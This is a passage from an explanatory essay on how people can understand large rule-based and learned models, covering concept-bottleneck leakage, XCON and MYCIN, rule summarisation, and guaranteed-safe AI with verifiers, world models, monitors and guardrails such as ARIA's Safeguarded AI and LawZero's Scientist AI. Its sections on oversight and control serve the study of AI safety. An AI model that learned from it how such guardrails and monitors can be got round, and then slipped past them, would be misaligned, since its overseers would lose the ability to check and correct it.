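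*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from November, uses a score developed in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). For a true concept c, its predicted version ĉ and an answer y, the leakage is

max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer and I is how much of it the concept removes. If having a guarantor is unrelated to repayment, the lender's model scores 1, the maximum.

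In June 2026, *Measuring What Matters* reported average leakage for four designs, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. A version that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. An energy-based design scored 0.002, but only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts explained nothing about the answer.

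*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels were unrelated to the picture or the answer, and retrained each model. A model that still predicts the answer well must be getting its information some other way, a problem called leakage. In a second test, they replaced the model's concept predictions with the true values, which lowers accuracy if the model relies on anything beyond those values. LF-CBM, an existing design, leaked strongly, while the researchers' own design showed no sign of leakage.

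One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before predicting the answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as imposing a bottleneck. Rounding would stop the lender's leak completely, but it doesn't stop every leak, because a network can still encode the answer in the concepts it gets wrong.

Rounding can also reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a model to its named concepts can make it substantially worse at its task. This is a reasonable argument for letting the model use extra information, but not for passing it through `has_guarantor`. With a separate input called "other evidence from the application", readers would at least know that the model's decision did not depend only on the named concepts.

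### Predicates that come from records

None of this applies when the inputs are recorded facts. In "if debt is above 10,000, deny", the debt is a number in the bank's database, and training can't change what it means. The same is true of age and prior offences in Rudin's three-rule list, and of the facts in a knowledge graph. A predicate that a learner invents from such facts may have an unhelpful name, but its clauses define it completely, so a person can look up what it means.

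Shortcuts are also impossible when every combination of concepts leads to a different answer and all of those answers occur in training. Marconato and colleagues give the example of two bits and the rule "twice the first plus the second", which produces a different number from 0 to 3 for each pair. Few practical tasks meet this condition. The driving task has 21 concepts and only four actions, so many different scenes call for the same action.

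Recorded facts can still be wrong. A column called `income` may contain unverified figures from application forms, and a column of prior offences may count arrests that never led to a conviction. But a bank can check a sample of incomes against payslips without knowing anything about the model, and the result applies to every rule that uses the column.

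## Case histories of large rule bases and methods for making them readable

Companies have employed people to maintain rule bases with thousands of rules since the 1980s, though the experiments did not test whether people could read that many. The best-known example is XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers to customers' orders. People wrote its rules by hand, so they had a reason for each rule and chose meaningful terms. A learned rule base of the same size would probably be harder to manage.

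### XCON and the people who maintained it

XCON checked customers' orders for Digital's VAX computers, which could combine hundreds of components. It corrected orders that contained incompatible parts or lacked an essential one, and worked out where every component should go in the cabinets. John McDermott and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University under the name R1. McDermott reported in *R1* (1980) that an early version had 772 rules and descriptions of 420 components.

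XCON grew from about 250 rules in a demonstration in April 1979 to about 3,300 in November 1983, when it also had 5,500 component descriptions, according to KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune*. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report that it had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change.

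Digital had not expected to need specialists to maintain XCON. Most of its first maintenance group were engineers with no expertise in AI, and none knew OPS-4, the language the rules were written in. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over XCON, which had only about 1,000 rules at that point. Digital later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship for people who would support such systems. Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

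The product knowledge in XCON eventually became too complex for one person to maintain. Digital therefore divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993, *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*). This is a sensible way to run a large program, but it means that no single reader understood all of XCON.

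People also found errors without reading the rules. Before XCON went into regular use, six experts examined its output for 50 orders, spending one or two hours on each. They found mistakes, the developers changed the rules, and XCON processed the orders again. According to KubeDojo, experts often couldn't think of an exception when asked for one but recognised it when they saw a faulty configuration. Checking outputs finds only the errors that the chosen orders trigger. Even after tens of thousands of orders, XCON had processed only some of the configurations that customers could ask for.

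Part of the difficulty was that XCON's rules read and changed a shared record of the partly built computer. One rule might add a disk drive to the record, and another might apply only if the record already contained one. To know when a rule would apply, a maintainer had to know what other rules could have done first. Some rules dealt with hardware, while others only controlled the order of the work, and both kinds looked alike.

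Digital's remedy was RIME, a new rule language that required developers to state each rule's job within a fixed series of steps. For example, one rule might propose a next action and another might carry it out. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier this could make maintenance while Digital was still writing the new version of XCON, and Judith Bachant, one of the three, worked at Digital. Their assessment is therefore an informed forecast by people close to the project, and it doesn't show whether maintainers later made fewer mistakes.

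AT&T tried to keep its rules readable by limiting what they could express. Its program PROSE configured telephone equipment, and some of the products changed almost as fast as Digital's. A typical rule was that a shelf with seven slots could hold at most seven circuit packs of two kinds combined. The rule language had no "not" and no general "or", and the software flagged many contradictions. Wright and colleagues report that product experts could easily understand the knowledge base with a little help, and often corrected misunderstandings during reviews. This is only the developers' impression, but PROSE is one of the few cases in which experts found errors by reading the rules.

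### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN, a program from Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred hand-written rules to diagnose serious infections and recommend antibiotics. One of its rules excluded tetracycline for children under eight. The rule didn't include the reason, which is that tetracycline can permanently discolour growing teeth. A student could apply the rule correctly without knowing this, but couldn't judge when to break it. If a child had a life-threatening infection and no other drug would work, a doctor might well accept the discoloured teeth.

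Clancey found in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN's rules left their strategy unstated, as well as their reasons. One rule checked that a patient was an adult before checking for alcoholism. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but it mattered here because MYCIN asked the doctor about each condition in turn. The age check stopped it from asking whether a small child drank too much. A reader could mistake the age limit for a medical fact about the infection.

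Clancey concluded that rules play different roles and have different kinds of justification, and that making these explicit would help people understand and modify the system. RIME applied much the same idea to XCON. Both cases suggest that a rule can be easy to follow and still omit what a reviewer needs to judge whether it is right.

Learned rules are harder to review than hand-written ones because there is no author to ask why a condition is there. The learner included it because it helped to fit the training data. If a learner had produced the rule about tetracycline, a reader would have to guess whether the age limit reflected a danger to teeth, a hospital's habits or chance. Hand-written rules also tend to fall into groups that experts recognise, such as those for power supplies or cabinets, which allowed Digital to divide up the work. Retraining can replace every learned rule at once,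 while XCON's maintainers had to relearn only about half of their rules each year.

Learned rules have one advantage over hand-written ones, because the learner can report how many training cases a rule covers and how often it was right. With either kind, it is hard to tell where a rule stops being valid. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that explicit representations of knowledge often do not specify its limits. For example, a bank could apply the five-rule loan list to a company, and nothing in the list would show that its author had considered only people.

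### Chess endgames and the human window

Chess provided an early test of whether experts could read learned rules. In the early 1980s, researchers used ID3, a program that learns decision trees, to classify endgame positions by how soon a player would win or lose. They carefully chose meaningful attributes of the board as inputs, but Ai and colleagues report that chess experts still had difficulty understanding the trees because they were so complex.

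Donald Michie, who later proposed the criteria for weak, strong and ultra-strong learning, explained such failures with the idea of a *human window*. A computer could play a chess endgame perfectly by looking up each move in a table of every position, which takes almost no calculation but far more memory than a person has. It could also store only the rules of chess and search all possible continuations, which takes little memory but far too much calculation for a person. People can use only methods that fall between these extremes and need a manageable amount of both memory and calculation. The later "cognitive window" has similar limits.

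Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, developed a remedy called *structured induction*. An expert breaks the problem into a few questions, then breaks those into simpler ones where necessary. For each of the simplest questions, the expert supplies attributes and examples, and ID3 learns a small tree. The answers from these trees serve as attributes for the tree one level up, until the top tree answers the original question.

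Splitting a decision tree into smaller ones can greatly reduce the total number of leaves. Suppose a bank requires an applicant to pass three checks, on income, payment record and security, and there are four ways to pass each one. A single tree that tests these 12 conditions in turn has 85 leaves, because it repeats the second check for each way of passing the first, and the third for each way of passing the first two. A separate tree for each check, plus a fourth that combines their results, gives the same decisions with 19 leaves in total. With six such checks, the single tree has 5,461 leaves and the separate trees have 37.

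Structured induction need not reduce accuracy, but it takes an expert's time and works only if the expert can find suitable questions. The evidence that it makes trees readable comes mainly from the chess players and researchers who built them. It would be more convincing if a chess player who had not helped choose the questions had predicted the trees' answers or found a mistake in the trees.

### Refactoring a program around shared predicates

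*Refactoring* tries to find this kind of structure automatically, after a program has been written or learned. Stephen Muggleton's program Duce, from 1987, took an intermediate step. It looked for patterns in a set of rules, proposed new concepts and asked a human expert to accept or reject each one. More recent systems can do without the expert. In 2021, Sebastijan Dumančić, Tias Guns and Andrew Cropper introduced Knorf, which works roughly as follows:

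1. It collects groups of conditions that occur together in the program's clauses.
2. It treats each group as the possible definition of a new predicate.
3. It uses a constraint solver to choose the definitions that make the whole program smallest, including the definitions themselves.
4. It replaces the chosen groups with the new predicates wherever they occur.

Suppose a group of k conditions occurs in n clauses. Replacing the group with one new condition removes n(k − 1) terms, but defining the new condition adds k + 1. A pair that occurs in two clauses is therefore not worth replacing, because the program would grow by one term. If five conditions occur together in forty clauses, the replacement saves 154 terms.

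Adding a "parent" predicate to the great-grandparent program cuts it from 32 terms to eight. The answers don't change, because refactoring of this kind only names conditions that were already there. Deleting redundant conditions with a SAT solver also leaves the answers unchanged. The great-grandparent program is a best case for refactoring, though, and a program with little repetition can't shrink much.

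It is less clear that refactoring helps people. Dumančić and colleagues found that refactored knowledge could make a learning system up to four times as accurate and halve its learning time, but they did not test whether people found it easier to read. In the experiments that did test people, separate definitions had no general benefit, but the programs were too short to gain much from them. A fair test would use a long program in which each new predicate replaces dozens of repetitions, and would include some predicates for which no familiar word exists.

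### Summarising a large rule set

A rule set with no exact short version can still have an approximate summary. Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, built a program that produces one by merging similar rules. The original model still makes the decisions, and people read the summary to find out how the model works.

The program first measures the distance between every two rules that give the same answer. For a numerical condition, this depends on how far apart the ends of the two ranges are. If a rule has no condition on some quantity, the program treats it as allowing the full range. It then merges the closest pair into one rule, whose ranges are just wide enough to include both originals. For example, suppose a bank has these two rules:

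- If income is between 20,000 and 30,000 and debt is above 10,000, deny.
- If income is between 30,000 and 50,000, debt is above 15,000 and the applicant has missed a payment, deny.

The merged rule is "if income is between 20,000 and 50,000 and debt is above 10,000, deny". The condition about missed payments disappears because only one of the rules had it.

Before accepting the merged rule, the program calculates what share of the original rules entirely inside it give the same answer. Adilova and colleagues call this share the *coherence coefficient*. If it meets a threshold set by the user, the merged rule replaces the rules it correctly covers. Any rule inside it with a different answer remains in the summary as an exception. The program repeats the process until it finds no more acceptable mergers.

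Adilova and colleagues tried the method on recordings of foetal heart rates, which they classified in two ways, and on applications for home equity credit. These are the results at the loosest threshold, which let up to 40% of the rules inside a merged rule disagree with it:

| Task | Rules before | Rules after | Conditions before | Conditions after | Agreement with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
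| Foetal recordings, 3 classes | 109 | 54 | 818 | 342 | 90% |
| Foetal recordings, 10 classes | 202 | 139 | 1,739 | 1,062 | 85% |
| Home equity credit, 2 classes | 384 | 158 | 3,019 | 941 | 73% |

These reductions are modest, and the loss of agreement is large. The credit summary still has 158 rules with about six conditions each, and it mispredicts the model's answer more than a quarter of the time, even though only two answers are possible. This is probably because the rules for acceptance and rejection were very similar, sometimes differing in a single condition, so broadening one easily made it cover cases that belonged to the other. A stricter threshold on the three-class task kept agreement at 98% but left 87 of the 109 rules.

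Models that predict numbers are easier to summarise if the reader will accept a range instead of an exact figure. One set of 396 rules predicted a property of alloys on a scale from 0 to about 0.77. Allowing ranges up to 0.05 wide reduced the set to 104 rules, with no exceptions. Allowing ranges up to 0.35 wide reduced it to 11 rules, but a range that wide covers almost half the scale.

Adilova and colleagues did not test these summaries on readers and left that to future work. They compared their method with pruning, which replaces the tree with a smaller one. The most heavily pruned version of the three-class tree had 26 rules, fewer than any summary of the full tree, but each round of pruning made the model less accurate. Someone who can accept the lower accuracy would probably do better with the smaller tree, because they can then read the model itself rather than a summary of it.

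### The cases a summary leaves out

A summary is easier to read because it leaves cases out, but an auditor may be looking for those cases. One summary of the foetal model contains a single-condition rule that classifies a recording as healthy if a measure called the histogram mode is below 148.5. This matches the full model on 881 recordings, or 97% of those the rule applies to. The full model classified the rest, roughly 27 recordings, as "suspect" or "pathological". The rule describes the model's usual behaviour well, but a doctor checking how the model recognises a foetus in danger would need to study those 27.

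The coherence coefficient can miss such errors because it counts whole rules. For example, the merged loan rule denies an applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 12,000, but neither original rule does. The merged rule could still have a perfect coefficient, since both rules inside it give the same answer. The agreement percentages reflect this kind of error only if the data include a similar applicant. For inputs unlike those in the data, the summary and the model may disagree by any amount.

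Merging also creates negative overlap. Each recording follows exactly one path through the original foetal tree, but it may match several summary rules that give different answers. A reader therefore can't cite a summary rule as a sufficient reason for the model's decision.

An auditor can still use the summary to rule out some approvals by the full model. Each original rule lies inside a summary rule with the same answer, so unless approval is the default, anyone the full model approves also meets at least one approval rule in the summary. If every approval rule in the summary requires fewer than three missed payments, the full model can't approve anyone with three or more. But if one of them does apply to people with three missed payments, the model may be at fault, or merging rules may just have removed a condition. Looser summaries keep fewer conditions, so they will support fewer of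 these proofs and raise more false alarms.

Summaries in English, including those that language models write, need not have even this property. Their authors can leave out or misstate any rule.

### Querying a model without reading all of it

People can also query the part of a large model that matters to them without changing the model. In the 1970s, MYCIN let doctors ask why it was requesting a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it displayed the relevant rules. Searching the loan rules for lower limits on income is the same kind of query.

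Adilova and colleagues show how a rejected credit applicant might use such a tool. The user finds the rule behind the rejection, and the program displays the most similar rules that lead to acceptance. In their example, rule 41 caused the rejection, and changing one quantity would make any of five other rules apply instead. The user has to look at only six of the 384 rules, and since these come from the model itself, the answer loses nothing through merging. (In this case the rules were themselves an approximation of a forest of 50 decision trees, so the forest might still treat the applicant differently.)

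A user can also start from a summary and query for more detail. With the alloys, a user began with the 11 broad rules and chose one that covered 133 of the original 396 rules. The program summarised those 133 in nine narrower rules. The user then picked 77 original rules that predicted low values, and the program produced nine more. After reading 29 rules in all, the user had a fairly detailed picture of one part of the model but only a rough one of the rest.

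It is unclear how well people would understand the answers. Readers of the arm-swelling model saw only the rules that applied to each patient and still found them hard to follow. People may also fail to ask the right question, just as the experts at Digital didn't think of exceptions until they saw a faulty configuration.

A summary can help by suggesting where to look. One merged rule in the credit example implied that a rejected applicant could be accepted by improving a combined measure of risk, but the program recorded that the rule had an exception. The user opened the four original rules and found one that rejected applicants whose risk measure was already high. An applicant who relied on the summary alone might have improved that measure and still been rejected.

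## What safety arguments require people to understand

A rejected loan applicant needs to understand one decision, but someone deciding whether an AI system may control a power grid has to consider every decision it might make, including those in situations nobody has thought of. Doing this by reading the whole system would be hard, since people had trouble answering what-if questions about just ten rules. A computer could instead prove that the system never does certain things. People would then have to understand only the proof's assumptions, which can be much smaller than the system.

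### The parts of a guaranteed-safe system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such plans, called *guaranteed-safe AI*. Each plan adds three components to the AI. A *safety specification* states formally which outcomes are acceptable. A *world model* predicts how the world will respond to the AI's actions. A *verifier* proves that, if the world behaves as the model predicts, the AI will meet the specification, or at least that the probability of the AI violating it is below some limit.

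A bank can write the specification that a raise must never cause an applicant to be denied a loan in one sentence: for all applicants x and y, if y differs from x only in having a higher income, and the bank approves x, then the bank approves y. This specification needs no world model because it refers only to the inputs and outputs of the loan policy. If the bank also required that no loan ever bankrupt the borrower, it would need a model of what happens to borrowers after they get the money, including layoffs and changes in interest rates.

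People don't have to understand the AI's *policy*, the procedure it uses to choose actions. The policy can be a neural network that nobody can interpret, since the guarantee comes from the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues think this could save a lot of work because a world model may be much simpler than a good policy. For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages, while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. They add that only experience will show whether the world model or the policy is easier to make readable in a particular domain.

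The specification is the part that people have to understand completely. It should be simulatable, meaning that a person can take any outcome and work out whether the specification allows it. A computer can't check the specification against what people want, because that would require a written statement of what they want, and the specification is supposed to be that statement. Even the one-sentence loan demand is easy to misread as a general promise that raises are harmless, when it doesn't protect an applicant who gets a raise and also takes on slightly more debt.

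Specifications about harm are much harder. A measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgments in ordinary cases but stop matching them once an AI optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider specifications written in logic that leave some concepts to a neural network. A person could then understand every line and still be wrong about what the specification requires, because the network might count red lights as pedestrians.

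A world model needs to be decomposable, but people don't have to simulate it. A computer can run an epidemic model while an epidemiologist judges whether its infection rates and contact patterns are plausible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide:

- At Level 1, the model is a learned simulator that nobody can read.
- At Level 2, people test a learned model by checking that it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed.
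- At Level 3, experts in the subject audit the whole model, which AI may have helped to write.
- At Level 4, a proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

(Level 0 has no world model, and Level 5 doesn't need one because the specification covers every possible world.)

Level 3 relies most heavily on people reading the model, but the paper proposes these audits without testing them. Learned world models for video games already run to thousands of lines. Experts could divide the lines among themselves, as Digital's maintainers did with XCON, but the most dangerous flaw may be an omission, which wouldn't appear in anyone's share.

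The verifier needs the least attention from people. Dalrymple and colleagues reserve the top level of their scale for proofs short enough for people to read and check, but they say formal proofs don't have to reach that level. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, and people need to understand only that program.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed making this the basis of AI safety. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, AI would replace neural networks with ordinary software, either written afresh or extracted from the networks, and supply a proof that the software meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs down to sensors and processors, because attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. One of their nearer-term examples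 is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

Until recently, such proofs took too much expert labour to be practical for most software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from a British research agency, estimates that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 27 person-years, or about a line and a half per person per working day.

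AI has greatly reduced the work of formal verification. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs in them that people had missed for years. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). At five seconds a line, a person would need 125 working years to read them. Reading them would also be a poor use of time, because a proof checker examines every step, however long the proof.

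The same approach works for learned policies. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, trains a neural network and then a decision tree that imitates it. Like Garrido-Merchán's procedure, it retrains the simpler model on situations that model reaches, and it gives the most weight to those where a wrong move would have serious consequences.

For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a decision tree with 31 nodes, and a solver proved within seconds that the tree never loses. The proof shows that each time the ball sets off, the paddle gets back in time to return it. The same argument then applies to the next stroke, so the proof doesn't need to follow a whole game.

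The tree for Atari's Pong had 769 nodes and played perfectly in tests. A person could read the small tree but would struggle with this one, while a solver could analyse both. However, the guarantee for the large tree was much weaker. It established only that small changes to the inputs in particular situations would not change the tree's move, not that the tree would always win.

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, chooses its advice to pilots from huge tables of numbers that an optimisation program computed, and nobody reads those tables entry by entry. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues described the motion of the two aircraft with a few equations. They then used a theorem prover to establish, for each kind of advice, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it can't get too close to the other aircraft. A computer could compare the entries in the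 tables with these safe regions.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and "too close" means within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. One pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, reacts after five seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity. That aircraft will have climbed 100 feet about 10.6 seconds after the advice. If the other aircraft stays level, the advice is safe as long as the two are at least 10.6 seconds away from coming within 500 feet horizontally. An aviation expert can check this reasoning without looking at any table entries.

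Jeannin and colleagues found cases where the version of ACAS X then under development gave advice that conflicted with their theorem. This is good evidence that people can find errors in a model they can't read if they can read the conditions it should meet.

The policy doesn't have to be symbolic. For a version of the system for drones, researchers compressed the tables into 45 small neural networks, and in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver to prove safety properties of these networks. A symbolic policy can still be worth having because a tree is usually easier for a solver to analyse, but that benefit doesn't depend on whether people can read the tree.

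### The statement still has to be read

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. A recent result in theoretical computer science shows how much this difference matters. The *exponential time hypothesis* is that, for some number c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is a version of the satisfiability problem in which each requirement involves three variables.

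In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the hypothesis is false, along with a version for Lean, a widely used proof checker. Lance Fortnow described the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For m clauses and n variables, the new algorithm takes time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The main part of the exponent is n multiplied by a factor, log log n / √log n, that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The running time therefore eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c. A reader who understands this knows, without following the proof, that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow accepted the result without verifying the proof.

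Ignoring the constant hidden by the big-O notation, the theorem's multiplier is about 0.7 for a million variables and still about 0.36 for 10^100 variables, so the algorithm is of no obvious help to a bank that uses a solver to explain loan decisions. The running time is still far from polynomial, so the result does not settle P versus NP.

A small change to the statement would have made the proof worthless. Suppose the statement in the Lean file had been that for *some* positive c, an algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than 2^(cn) steps, instead of for *every* positive c. That is easy to prove, because trying all 2^n combinations of values takes less than 2^(2n) steps once n is large enough. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement carefully would notice that the result was not new.

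The difference can also be smaller. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who cited the paper's exact running time as machine-checked would be wrong.

A theorem's definitions are also part of its statement. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that even obvious claims about running time are hard to formalise, because Lean requires a proof that each simple operation takes at most a given number of steps on a defined machine. A bad definition could let one "step" do unlimited work, and then 3-SAT would take one step. A short theorem can therefore depend on many lines of definitions that somebody has to read.

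People must also check how Lean came to accept the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, recommends running certain tests before trusting AI-written Lean code. These tests are needed because a Lean file can introduce new axioms, and a proof of anything will pass if one of its axioms assumes the conclusion. The checker can also have errors. The guide mentions a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, that could make it accept a false proof.

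Problems with a proof's axioms and bugs in its checker are manageable. A program can list the axioms that a proof uses, and a second checker written by different programmers is unlikely to have the same bug as the first. But judging whether a definition matches what people mean by "running time" requires a person who knows the subject, and even an expert may not be able to judge a definition of "harm".

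### When nobody can read the world model

A proof about a system's effects holds only for the world its model describes. The theorem about the two aircraft does not cover a pilot who reacts after eight seconds. An aviation expert can spot the assumption about reaction time because it is one of only a handful. If the world model were a neural network or a program of a million lines, people might no longer be able to tell what the proof assumes. They would then have to judge whether the model is right, which could be just as hard as judging whether the policy is safe.

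Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε at one in a million, a guarantee for 1,000 steps holds with a probability of at least 99.9%. With ε at one in a thousand, that minimum falls to 37%. To use the formula, someone has to supply ε. Tests can estimate it for familiar situations, but the guarantee matters most in unfamiliar ones. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want monitors that detect when the world stops matching the model and hand control to a simpler backup system.

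They also argue that AI can pose a serious danger only if accurate world models are possible, because an AI must predict the world well to carry out complicated plans reliably. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection. The accurate predictions could come from a neural network, and accuracy alone doesn't let an expert audit it.

A world model can be readable without predicting everything. Instead of predicting where a pedestrian will go next, a traffic model can allow any movement at up to three metres per second. The verifier must then show that the car is safe whatever the pedestrian does within that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour because they doubt that any model of people could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

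Anyone can understand and criticise the speed limit in that model, but it makes the car very cautious. A pedestrian standing three metres from the car's path could reach it in one second. A car that brakes at six metres per second squared can stop in that time only if it is going no faster than about 22 kilometres per hour. It would have to slow to that speed past every busy pavement, and its owners would be tempted to ask for a less readable model that allows higher speeds.

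Another response is to insist that AI use symbolic models from the start. The 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* disputes the popular view that neural networks are opaque because they are made of large blocks of numbers adjusted by training. It attributes the opacity mostly to the subject matter, because a system that predicts people's writing as well as GPT-4 did has to capture a great deal about the world and would be hard to interpret in any form. The essay also argues that intelligence may require large numbers of simple connected units, and that matrices are easier to study than the known alternatives, such as biological brains.

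AnyBURL's rule sets and logic gate networks are fully symbolic, yet nobody can read them as a whole. But form can still matter a great deal. For example, hand-written predicates shortened the DoorKey policy.

One reply to *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* describes a hypothetical chatbot that programmers write by hand in Python. It would contain a chess engine, an algebra package and a long list of facts, including facts about penguins. The program would be enormous, but a person who wanted to know how it played chess could read only the chess engine. This is a fair point about organisation, but the programmers choose these modules, whereas a learned program might not have any that people recognise.

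Another critic argued that networks of simple units outperform higher-level designs only when developers don't know what kind of solution a problem needs. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* responds that intelligence is more or less the ability to cope with unfamiliar domains.

The two sides may have different domains in mind when they discuss safety arguments. Engineers already know the physics of aircraft and the instructions of a processor, so they can write a compact world model and check an AI against it. Nobody has a compact theory of everything a general-purpose assistant might affect, and writing the model in logic seems unlikely to produce one.

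### Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI in late 2026

Two programmes have dealt with this difficulty in different ways. ARIA, the agency behind the call for proposals, runs one of them, a £59 million programme also called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed-safe paper, was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could deliver economic benefits under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

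In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that frontier AI had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to develop its own specialised AI to use its tools. It cancelled that work, for which it had set aside £18 million. Nora Ammann, who later took over as director, wrote in the updated programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

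The programme now builds tools for writing formal models and checking proofs, with an initial focus on cybersecurity. It was still taking proposals this autumn and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Software is a favourable domain because the world model is largely a description of how a processor runs code. Even so, ARIA points out that processor behaviour is typically specified only in prose documents several hundred pages long, with ambiguities that come to light when two manufacturers' chips behave differently.

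Ammann says that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will still have to read and audit these carefully. The programme funds work on interfaces that would help auditors by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, but this is still a research goal.

ARIA also plans to test specifications by attacking the systems that meet them. In each eight-week cycle, one group spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, and an independent group spends a week trying to break it. A successful attack on correctly verified software would reveal a gap in the specification or the assumptions. But like the experts' checks of XCON's output, this method finds only the gaps that somebody manages to trigger.

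Yoshua Bengio, another author of the guaranteed-safe paper, is developing a guardrail that relies less on people reading the world model. The guardrail would use *Scientist AI*, a system that his organisation, LawZero, is designing to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

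In the version Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a neural network learns to generate many theories of the world, each in proportion to how probable it is given the data. The guardrail can then account for harm that only some plausible theories predict. Training can encourage readable theories by requiring that a theory change little when it is translated into ordinary language and back. That would help auditors, but it wouldn't prove that the words mean what the auditors think they mean, because a theory that used "pedestrian" for red lights could also come back unchanged.

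Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported in July 2026 that LawZero had a formal safety case for such a system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero had since been building the system. A Chinese-language PR Newswire release says Canada and Germany have together promised up to $300 million. People who use Scientist AI will have to rely mainly on its probabilities being right, since nobody could read every theory behind them. Tests can show whether the probabilities are accurate for common events, but they will be much less informative about rare disasters.

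### The duty to explain a single decision

People affected by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation, and a proof about the system as a whole would not satisfy it. *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025, case C-203/22) began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the Court's press release. EU data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it, and another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the phrase requires.

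The Court ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of their personal data it used and how. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22* summarises this as a duty to explain rather than to disclose the algorithm. In the Court's view, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

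A lender therefore can't meet the duty by handing over 5,000 rules, however clear each one is. It might do so with an opaque model, though, because the Court suggested telling customers how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A computer can search for such a change, and the customer only has to understand the answer.

The five-rule loan list shows how little such an explanation may reveal about the model's overall behaviour. The applicant who earned 21,000, had a guarantor and owed 12,000 was denied only because of the raise. The bank could truthfully tell this person that a debt of 10,000 would have led to approval, which sounds reasonable. It could also truthfully say that an income of 19,000 would have led to approval, which would expose the flaw. A bank that wanted to avoid awkward questions would give the first explanation.

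A proof, by contrast, can show that a rule list has a property without explaining a particular decision. Suppose the bank corrected the list and proved that a raise can never cause an applicant to be refused a loan. An auditor would have good reason to be satisfied, but a rejected customer would still not know why the bank had turned them down.

The understanding that people need therefore depends on the part of the system and on who is asking:

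| Part | Understanding required | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | None, if a proof covers it | Solvers have analysed VIPER's trees and small neural networks for drones |
| Proof | None, if people trust the checker | Claude's proofs about 123 libraries run to 180 million lines |
| Proof checker | Specialists must understand all of it | A few hundred lines can be enough, though Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug |
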